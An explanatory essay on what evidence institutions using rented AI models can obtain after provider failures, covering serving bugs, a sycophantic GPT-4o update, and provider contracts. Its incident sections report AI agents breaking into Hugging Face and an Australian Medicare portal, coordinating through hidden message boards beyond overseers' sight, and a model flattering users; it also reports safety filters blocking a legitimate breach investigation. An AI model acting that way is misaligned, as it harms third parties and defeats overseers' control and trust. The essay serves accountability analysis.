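# What evidence deployers can demand after an AI model provider's failure

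## What a deployer needs to know after a provider's failure, and cannot see

Most institutions that use large AI models did not train them. A hospital that summarises patient notes, or a bank that screens payments, usually rents a model from another company and sends it text over a network. The model provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer is the institution that builds on the model or uses it in its own work. (EU law uses "deployer" more narrowly, for an organisation that puts an AI system to use, and calls a firm that builds its own AI system on somebody else's model a "downstream provider".) When something goes wrong on the provider's side, the deployer still has to answer to its own patients, customers and regulators for what the model did in the meantime, but most of the evidence is on computers that belong to someone else.

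### How a model reaches an institution

In the most direct arrangement, the deployer's software sends a request to the provider's API, the network interface through which one program uses another, and the provider's machines send back a response. Often other companies are in between. A host, commonly a cloud company, runs the provider's model on its own machines and sells access to it. A software vendor may also build a product on top of the model, and then the deployer never deals with the provider.

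In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced links of this sort through more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, many of them in several roles. Their map leaves out private deals, which make up most of a deployer's own chain. Each party knows mainly about its own part of the work. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes application developers who send inputs to a model and receive its outputs but may have no insight into the model itself. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says that developers have privileged knowledge of the model, but that its actual effects depend on where and how a deployer uses it. NTIA therefore wants information to flow in both directions.

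A hypothetical but fairly ordinary insurer receives 3,000 claims a day. Its software sends the text of each claim to a language model, which is instructed to sort it into one of three queues: pay at once, pass to an adjuster, or investigate for fraud. The insurer buys the model through the cloud host that already stores its data. One morning a manager reads in a notice on the provider's website that a fault degraded some of the model's responses during a two-week period that ended ten days ago. The insurer sorted 42,000 claims in that period.

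EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of insurers already used generative AI, but most had not gone beyond a proof of concept. This insurer is therefore ahead of most of its peers in using a model for live work. It is typical in relying on outside providers, since insurers mostly buy finished tools or build on models that others have trained, according to EIOPA's announcement of the results (2026).

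Using a model through a cloud host changes which records each party can see. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. It copies the provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider does not see customers' prompts, the model's answers or the service's logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. This protects privacy but makes a fault harder to trace, because the provider may know what broke, the host ran the machines on which it broke, and only the insurer knows which claim belongs to which request.

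The insurer also can't count on the host having kept a copy. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days for some models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, because the provider requires that AWS staff be able to review them. For others, such as Claude Opus 4.8, it stores neither. The oldest affected request is already 24 days old when the manager reads the notice, so even if AWS stored it, AWS will keep it for at most six more days.

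### What can change while the name stays the same

Every request names a model. Some names denote a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier. Others are aliases, which stay the same while the provider changes the snapshot behind them, so a deployer that builds on an alias accepts that the model may change unexpectedly. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias by design. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it moved to a new snapshot on 7 October and again on 24 November, and recommends other models for production work.

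A snapshot is safer, but it fixes only the model, and a response also depends on other parts of the system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide a served system into three layers.

The bottom layer is the model layer, which includes the weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights behind a model ID. Numerical precision also belongs to this layer, and not all hosts disclose it. Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format and names the format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

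The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the safety filters that screen requests and answers, and the router that decides which machine or model handles a request. A provider can change all of this without changing the model name. Anthropic acknowledges that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change under a fixed ID, and that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". Hosts also add their own components. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it.

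The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding products, including a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers. The API was unaffected. If our insurer had been a customer, its programmers might have had weeks of poor results while its claims system ran as before.

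An insurer that notices a change in its model can first rule out an upgrade it asked for. Microsoft explains that an Azure customer can set a deployment to move to each new default version automatically, to move only when the current version expires, or to stay on its version until the model is retired and the deployment stops working. The insurer may have forgotten which option it chose, but it can check the current version in the host's portal in a few minutes.

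### Kinds of provider failure

A provider failure is one that originates with the provider rather than the deployer. Five kinds are worth distinguishing because each leaves different traces.

In a serving fault, the intended model runs incorrectly. The provider didn't mean to change anything, so it publishes no release note beforehand. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. An undisclosed adjustment to a safety filter counts, even if the weights stay the same and the provider has no bad intent.

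In a security breach, an outsider gets into the provider's systems. The model's answers may remain good, so testing them won't reveal that customers' data has leaked. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own, and it misbehaves when it does something nobody authorised, such as deleting files. The deployer then needs the record of the agent's actions and the instructions it had, since the provider may well blame the deployer's instructions.

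The last kind of failure is a false or incomplete statement about the model, its test results or an earlier incident. It does the most damage to an inquiry because a deployer usually learns of the other four kinds from the provider's statements.

A deployer that sees a model's behavior change cannot tell from outside whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness, as *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) acknowledges. The researchers ran 25 programming prompts through several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took to suggest a silent change in infrastructure. That is possible, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and with so few runs, chance explains the failure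 about as well.

### The questions afterwards

The manager who has read the notice needs answers to five questions.

1. Did the failure affect us?
2. Which of our requests, or which of our data, did it affect?
3. What was the cause?
4. Is the fix in place where our requests run?
5. Would we find out if it happened again?

Suppose the notice says that 0.5 per cent of all requests were affected. The insurer should expect about 210 bad responses among its 42,000 if the fault affected requests at random, but it may not have. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on faults in August and September 2025, describes a routing error that was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. The rate also varied by host, with a peak of 16 per cent of one model's requests in the worst hour but only 0.18 per cent on Bedrock. This insurer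 could therefore have received no bad responses, or thousands, with the same overall percentage.

Knowing that about 210 claims went wrong is of little use to the insurer without knowing which ones, because some errors cost it money in wrongly paid claims and others leave people with wrecked kitchens waiting in the fraud queue. The insurer could sort all 42,000 claims again on the repaired model and compare the results, but some claims near the line between two queues would land differently even if there had been no fault. The model law on data security for US insurers, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers breaches but not a model that merely sorts claims badly. It requires an insurer to investigate cybersecurity events, give notice within 72 hours of determining that a reportable one has occurred, and oversee its outside service providers.

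The cause matters mostly because it narrows the search for affected claims. A routing error affects all sorts of claims, whereas a safety filter that has become too strict would affect particular ones, such as those with graphic descriptions of injuries, so the insurer would know where to look first.

A provider can fix its own service before the fix reaches every cloud platform that hosts its models. When Anthropic published its account of the 2025 routing error, the fix was complete on its own platforms and on Google's cloud but still rolling out on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who read only that the company had "resolved" the issues would have wrongly concluded that the rollout there was finished.

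An honest postmortem does not settle the fifth question, which is about the future. The insurer in the example found out because a manager happened to read a web page. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI noted in its changelog, among product announcements, that it had fixed a bug that degraded image understanding in two models whose names did not change. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations and retry affected workflows. This advice was useful to those who saw it, but the entry did not say what share of requests was affected or how to identify them.

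### What the provider holds and the deployer lacks

Why can't the insurer simply work all this out for itself? The best inventory of the obstacles comes from litigation. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied court cases over AI and other automated systems and identified seven sources of asymmetry between the party that controls a system and the party that wants evidence about it. Here they are, applied to the insurer:

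- Model: the provider has the weights and can inspect the model's internal activity. The insurer can send inputs and read outputs, and only for versions still on offer.
- Data: the provider has the training data, the human feedback and the benchmark data. The insurer has its own claims.
- Documentation: the provider has the records of design decisions, which are hard to infer from outside and, being so revealing, are generally highly confidential.
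- Logs and operational traces: the provider or the host may know which server handled a request and under which settings. The insurer has whatever its own software saved.
- Expertise: the provider employs people who know the system. Without such people the insurer will struggle to ask a precise question, or to notice an evasive answer.
- Compute: the provider has the processing power for large-scale tests. The insurer pays for every repeated request.
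- Infrastructure: the provider has internal tools for running and analysing its models, and the insurer would have to build its own.

The authors consider the last three neglected, and the example supports this, since a complete set of server logs would do little for an insurer with no one able to read them. The list omits bargaining power, perhaps because courts can compel the release of evidence that a customer can only request. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which looks at companies that build hiring software on general-purpose models under EU law, includes bargaining power among the advantages of model providers that those companies cannot match.

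The seven come from court cases, and applying them here takes some care because the deployer was the party resisting disclosure in several of those cases. One such deployer was UnitedHealth, which patients' families sued over a model used in decisions about post-acute care. A policyholder whose claim went to the wrong queue would be in much the same position with our insurer as the insurer is with the provider.

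The problem that the paper calls a "Catch-22" does carry over. To justify access, the requesting party needs facts that it can get only through access. The insurer asks for the routing records of its requests, the provider asks which responses were bad, and the insurer cannot tell without those records. But the paper also argues that one kind of access can often substitute for another, which seems to me its most practical idea. The insurer could answer the first two questions without the weights by matching a list of the affected request identifiers against its own records, and that list would expose no trade secret that I can think of.

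### Grades of evidence

The insurer has to judge how far it can rely on whatever evidence it collects. Three grades are enough for most purposes, and a bag of flour illustrates them. The weight of one kilogram printed on the label is stated evidence, because the customer has only the seller's word for it. An inspector's seal on the shop's scales is examined evidence, because an outsider has tested the scales and reported the result. The weight is also checkable, because the customer can weigh the bag at home.

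The notice on the provider's website is stated evidence. The model name returned with each response is also stated evidence, though less obviously, because the provider fills in that field and no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered a public way to verify that the system behind the name matches the one in the published evaluation. A report by an outside auditor who had read the incident records would be examined evidence. The insurer's own saved requests and responses are checkable evidence.

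The grade depends on who can verify a claim, not on whether the claim is true or how much it covers. A stated account may be accurate and many pages long, while checkable evidence is often narrow. For example, the insurer can confirm from its own records that a given insurance claim went to the fraud queue on the third day of the fault, but not that the fault sent it there.

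## What providers have disclosed after failures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long accounts of their failures since the spring of 2025. Victims, journalists and a parliament have added information about some of the same incidents, so deployers can now see roughly what information comes out after a failure and how long it takes. Nearly everything in the companies' accounts is stated evidence, though some of it could still be very useful to a customer.

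### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. Its engineers found three separate bugs.

The routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads traffic over the servers, made it far worse, and the share peaked at 16 per cent on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's cloud. These figures count requests, so they understate how many people were affected. About 30 per cent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's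 coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second bug, introduced on 25 August, corrupted the models' output. Occasionally a model put a few Thai or Chinese characters in its answer to an English question, or made an obvious syntax error in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own service.

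The third bug affected how Anthropic's servers chose each token (a word or part of one). A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then draws one at random from the likeliest. To find the likeliest quickly, the servers used an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. In December 2024, engineers had written a workaround for a related symptom, and it happened to hide the compiler fault too. In late August they replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix, which exposed the fault. Whether errors occurred depended on factors such as how many requests a server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

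Anyone who had saved the models' answers could search those from late August for stray Thai letters, and a hit would be checkable evidence of the corruption bug. They could not search for the routing error in this way, because misrouted requests returned ordinary answers of lower quality, and Anthropic published neither a list of those requests nor a way to look one up. Anthropic also did not disclose what share of requests the compiler bug affected. It confirmed that bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it undid the change as a precaution, so Sonnet 4's users never learned whether the bug had affected them.

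Anthropic's tests missed the damage. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries changes on a small group first, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores did not drop noticeably. The fault misrouted 0.8 per cent of requests. Even if all of those requests had produced wrong answers, a benchmark score would have fallen by less than one point, and Anthropic admits that its evaluations were noisy.

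Privacy controls slowed the search for the cause. Engineers could not freely read customers' conversations, particularly those nobody had submitted as feedback, so they lacked the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Deployers therefore have good reason to keep their own copies of conversations, which may be the only ones anybody can examine.

The numbers also came late. Until the postmortem appeared on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began, customers had only short notices on a status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September the company gave dates for two resolved bugs there and said the first had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. About Opus 4.1 it said only that it was monitoring reports of degradation, although, by the postmortem's dates, a week had passed since engineers reversed the change that corrupted that model's answers.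 It listed only its own services as affected, so an insurer that bought Sonnet 4 through Bedrock could easily have wrongly concluded that the incident did not concern it. Some dates also differ by a day between the notices and the postmortem, so anyone searching saved records should allow a margin on both sides.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chatbot. The updated model ran as intended but behaved badly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

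OpenAI also explained how it came to release the update, which providers seldom do. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that can block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not test for it.

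The contrary evidence came from OpenAI's in-house experts, who talk to each new model before launch. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Customers could not have discovered the testers' doubts from outside, and those doubts make the good test results less reassuring. A provider can truthfully report that a model passed its evaluations while its own staff have misgivings that no evaluation measures. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is weaker. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, were each harmless alone but had combined badly. This is plausible, since people tend to reward agreement, but OpenAI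 published no data that outsiders could use to test it.

The dates make it fairly easy to find the affected conversations. An institution whose staff used GPT-4o in ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April can treat all of those conversations as suspect. An institution that had built its own product on GPT-4o through the API could not tell from the disclosure whether its product was affected, because OpenAI wrote only about ChatGPT. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, and it conceded that its release notes contained too little about what had changed.

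The full account was OpenAI's second post about the failure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, confirmed the rollback and listed general remedies such as better training techniques and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that first post as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. A customer who stopped looking after the first post would have missed nearly all the useful information.

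### A second round of complaints about Claude

When users complained about Claude's coding products in spring 2026, Anthropic again had trouble telling the reports from normal variation. On 23 April the company gave the dates of the three changes responsible, which affected Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
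- On 26 March it began to clear a model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model went on working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

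This account is more useful to deployers than the one from 2025. The second change affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a software firm with its own session records could identify those at risk. Anthropic also identified the numbered versions of Claude Code that contained the repairs. A customer can therefore check at least part of the answer to the fourth question, whether the fix is in place, by looking up which version its programmers have installed.

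According to the account, the bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the faults at first, and Anthropic credited users who had sent in examples with making the repairs possible.

In September 2025 the company had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems. Those promises applied to the servers, while the new faults were in the products built around the model. But users found the problem first both times, and a postmortem's list of planned improvements is weak evidence that the provider will catch the next fault.

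LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for degrading Claude Code "silently" for seven weeks, and argues that developers need a signal during an incident more than a detailed explanation afterwards. "Silently" is a little unfair to the first change, which Anthropic had explained to users in an in-product message. The criticism of the timing is harder to answer, because an explanation in late April was little help to a programmer who had spent March wondering whether the fault lay in the tool or in their own instructions.

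### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets. The deployers in this case were OpenAI's customers, who wanted to know whether the agents had also reached the service and data they relied on.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It had found no tampering with public models, was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens. This is a good first notice because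 it separates what the company had established from what it was still investigating and tells users what action to take.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models over an API, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, since real attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends them. It finished the work on its own machines with an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Other institutions should know before an incident that these filters can block an investigation.

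On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. A deployer would ask its provider the same question, but OpenAI's own agents had caused this breach. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own alert to 19 July and the link between the two cases to 20 July. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The finding that OpenAI's agents were responsible therefore rests on records from both companies, which makes it much stronger than a statement by either one.

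OpenAI (2026) went public on 21 July, confirming that its models were responsible and writing that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true, but the statement left out the date. The alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice, and without the date a reader could have supposed that OpenAI had noticed the intrusion while it was going on. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

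On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported several demands for more information than OpenAI's thin statement had given. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted far more detail about the case and more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, a co-founder who has left the company, asked for a detailed transcript and whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points to investigate, and the security company Penligent listed eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, including what the agents had accessed. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. None of the questions Forlini quotes concerned OpenAI's own customers, so a deployer cannot count on public pressure to get its questions answered.

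Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) emphasised the contrast. In the bullet points, OpenAI said that a model it had first described as "pre-release" was an internal prototype never meant for the public, and that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference how the agents had worked together through a hidden message board, according to Fortune (2026).

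The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August and contained the facts that reflected worst on OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. A reader relying on the July statement alone would have judged the company's monitoring too favourably.

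### The answer for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI did not mention customers' data or the production service in its statement of 21 July or in the updates later that month. In its August report, it said the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". The company repeated this in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A bank that relied on the July statement and its updates would have waited 36 days for this information.

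The sentence may well be true, but customers can't check it. OpenAI's report describes agents that gained administrator access to a cluster of its research machines and obtained tokens for a service that stores secrets such as passwords and keys. Whether customers were safe depends on how well OpenAI separates its research systems from its production systems, and customers can't see either system.

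The security company CrowdStrike validated "key findings" of the inquiry, but OpenAI does not specify whether these included the finding about customers. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved during roughly the week of the breach. Their review could not confirm or refute the finding about customers either, because it left out the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, as Fortune (2026) later pointed out. Deployers therefore still have only OpenAI's word for the finding that matters most to them.

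Customers had a further reason to worry because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. OpenAI says the tests ran without the commercial version's safeguards. When it added ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a deployer that builds its own agent through the API writes its own instructions and much of the surrounding software, so it can't infer from that figure how its agent would behave.

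### Incidents that came out late

Some failures become public only because someone other than the provider finds them. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki, whose moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down, though the evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

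In a reply printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode similar to cases of misalignment (unintended behaviour by a model) that it had already shared. It added that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Where no rule applies, the provider decides which incidents to disclose, so a deployer that finds no public account cannot conclude that nothing happened.

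Even the victim of a failure may wait months to hear about it. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard nothing until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government now plans penalties for AI companies that do not report cyber incidents quickly.

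Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own record. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there began to deal with it. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, a delay for which the Australian government was responsible. A deployer can avoid such delays on its own side by giving its provider the address of someone who will read a security notice the same day.

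In the email, OpenAI described how its model had made the server carry out instructions and read parts of internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and it offered supporting evidence. Services Australia could check some of this because it owned the server, and by 15 September its staff had confirmed the weakness. But the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done with that weakness until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Even an institution that controlled the server needed the provider to explain what the agent had done. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents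 by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### The five questions and the answers so far

In the table, the party asking is a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI in the first four cases and Services Australia in the last.

| Question | Anthropic's serving bugs, 2025 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude Code changes, 2026 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it affect us? | Models and dates given; shares of requests for one bug only | Yes, in ChatGPT; no answer for the API | Yes, in three products; no, for the API | No, on OpenAI's word, after 36 days | Yes, after 83 days |
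| Which requests or data? | No list; stray characters can be searched for | All GPT-4o chats in ChatGPT from 24 to 29 April | Dates and models; idle sessions for one bug | No customer data, on OpenAI's word | Parts of internal files; no sign of patients' records |
| What was the cause? | Detailed, but unsettled for Sonnet 4 | An early assessment, without data | Detailed | Detailed, in August | An agent that went beyond its task; details in a private briefing |
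| Is the fix in place where we run? | Yes at Anthropic and Google; still under way on Bedrock | Yes, in ChatGPT | Yes, with a version number to check | OpenAI reported no fault in production; it tightened its research systems | The agency closed the portal itself |
| Would we find out next time? | Promise of better tests | Promise to announce updates | Promise of wider tests, after users again noticed first | Promise of better alerts and escalation inside OpenAI | New OpenAI disclosure framework; planned Australian penalties |

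## What contracts with model providers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to publish their accounts of past failures and what to include. A customer that wants to be sure of an explanation after the next failure needs a promise in advance, most naturally in the contract. Most customers have a standard contract, which they accept by clicking a button or starting to use the service.

Each company spreads its terms over several documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the general terms, and its *Data Processing Addendum*, which is part of the same contract, covers personal data and security. OpenAI has a similar pair. It published a services agreement in May 2025 and replaced it on 1 January 2026, the same day its data addendum took effect (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the automated terms archive ConductAtlas, quotes passages from the new agreement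 on notice of updates and excluded damages, and these match the old version. AWS, as a host, updated its customer agreement in June (AWS, 2026) and the accompanying service terms in May (AWS, 2026).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI (agreement of 2025, addendum of 2026) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers | "As is" | Service matches its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | "As is", including other companies' content |
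| Most a customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' payments for the service at fault |
| Uptime | No commitment in the general terms | No commitment in the agreement | Credits under separate agreements for each service |
| Notice of a security breach | Within 48 hours, for personal data | "Without undue delay", for personal data | In a separate data addendum |
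| Audit | Auditors' reports on request; customer's own audit, normally once in 12 months | Auditors' reports once a year; a summary can replace the customer's own audit where the law permits | In the same addendum |
| Notice of changes | No duty to announce model changes in the general terms | By email, if an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a material function |
| Testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering, broadly defined | Benchmarks allowed, on conditions |

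### Little recourse for a bad answer

OpenAI's warranty about its documentation is the most useful line in the table for a deployer. OpenAI defines "documentation" to include whatever it makes publicly available. If a public page describes a snapshot as fixed and OpenAI then swaps the model behind it, the customer can complain of a breach of contract. The warranty would help much less with a fault that spoils one answer in 200, because documentation describes what a service does but seldom gives an accuracy rate for a task such as sorting insurance claims. OpenAI also does not guarantee that it will correct defects, and ConductAtlas (2026) found that disclaimer still in the terms this July.

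Anthropic's public commitment never to change the weights behind a model ID has a weaker contractual basis. The commitment appears on a documentation page, whereas Anthropic defines the whole agreement as its commercial terms plus the documents they incorporate, such as the usage policy and the price list. Anthropic also disclaims every warranty that those terms don't expressly give. A lawyer might still be able to rely on the commitment, but a customer shouldn't assume that it is an enforceable contract term.

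If the insurer pays one cent to have each claim sorted, at 3,000 claims a day it spends about $11,000 a year. The cap on liability would limit its recovery to that amount, even if a fault led it to pay a single fraudulent claim for $40,000. It might recover less, because all three companies exclude indirect losses and the provider would argue that a wrongly paid claim is one. Legal fees would probably exceed the cap, so the insurer has little reason to sue, and the provider has little financial reason to find out what happened to this one customer's claims.

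Customers can't easily share the cost of gathering evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions. OpenAI's agreement groups similar cases, but only if at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days of one another.

An uptime commitment would not have helped in any of the serving faults of 2025. An AWS customer can ask for a refund for periods when a service was "unavailable", as that service's agreement defines the word. Anthropic's misrouted requests all got answers, but the answers were worse.

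### The duty to give notice covers only personal data

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to tell customers about security breaches that affect personal data, but not about failures in general. Anthropic must give notice when a breach of its security leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of "Customer Personal Data", or to unauthorised access to it. OpenAI's definition is nearly the same, but it calls personal data "Customer Data", a term Anthropic uses for everything a customer submits. So neither company has to report the theft of, for example, the insurer's secret instructions for spotting fraud if the theft includes no personal data.

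A serving fault does not meet the definition, because nobody has breached the provider's security. I doubt that garbling a claimant's name would count as having "altered" personal data, because the alteration must result from a security breach and, in Anthropic's case, must affect data the customer submitted, not the model's answer. A harmful update like the one to GPT-4o and a false statement about test results also fall outside the definition, because neither involves a security breach.

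The two definitions cover only some misbehavior by agents. Neither requires the intruder to be human or to come from outside, so a provider would very likely have to give notice if its own agent read customers' records without authority. But it would not have to notify customers if the agent attacked somebody else and left their data unaffected. If OpenAI is right that the Hugging Face breach did not affect its customers' data, the addendum did not require it to tell them anything, so their long wait for an answer did not breach it. The definitions also don't cover an agent that a deployer runs on its own machines and that deletes the deployer's files, because the provider's security is intact.

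Under this wording, a deployer that trusts its provider and receives no breach notice can conclude that the provider is not aware of a breach of the deployer's personal data, but nothing about the quality of the model's answers.

Anthropic's 48-hour deadline also starts when it learns of the breach. OpenAI sets no number of hours. The victim in the Medicare case was not a customer, but if a 48-hour deadline had applied from OpenAI's own record of the incident, the news would have come almost four weeks sooner, though still about eight weeks after the breach.

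Anthropic's addendum is also more specific than OpenAI's about what a notice will tell the customer. Where reasonably possible, Anthropic will give the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedies, and it will cooperate with the customer's investigation. OpenAI promises "reasonable assistance" but doesn't list what its notice will include.

One clause in OpenAI's services agreement comes closer to covering the quality of the service. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI will email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on 30 days' notice. But the clause doesn't cover faults that arise without an update, and "functionality" more naturally means features than accuracy. OpenAI also decides whether an update meets this test, and it had expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle.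 Even when the clause applies, it lets the customer leave the contract but doesn't require OpenAI to explain what happened.

### Audits and retired models

Anthropic lets a customer, or an outside auditor the customer appoints, audit its controls and its compliance with the data addendum. The two sides must first agree on scope, dates and confidentiality. Audits are limited to one every 12 months unless there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator requires one. The customer normally pays both sides' expenses, but after a security breach Anthropic pays its own. Anthropic must admit an auditor even if it has an annual certificate.

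OpenAI has more room to refuse inspections. It allows them only to the extent that data protection law requires, and where the law permits, it can give customers a summary of its auditors' reports instead.

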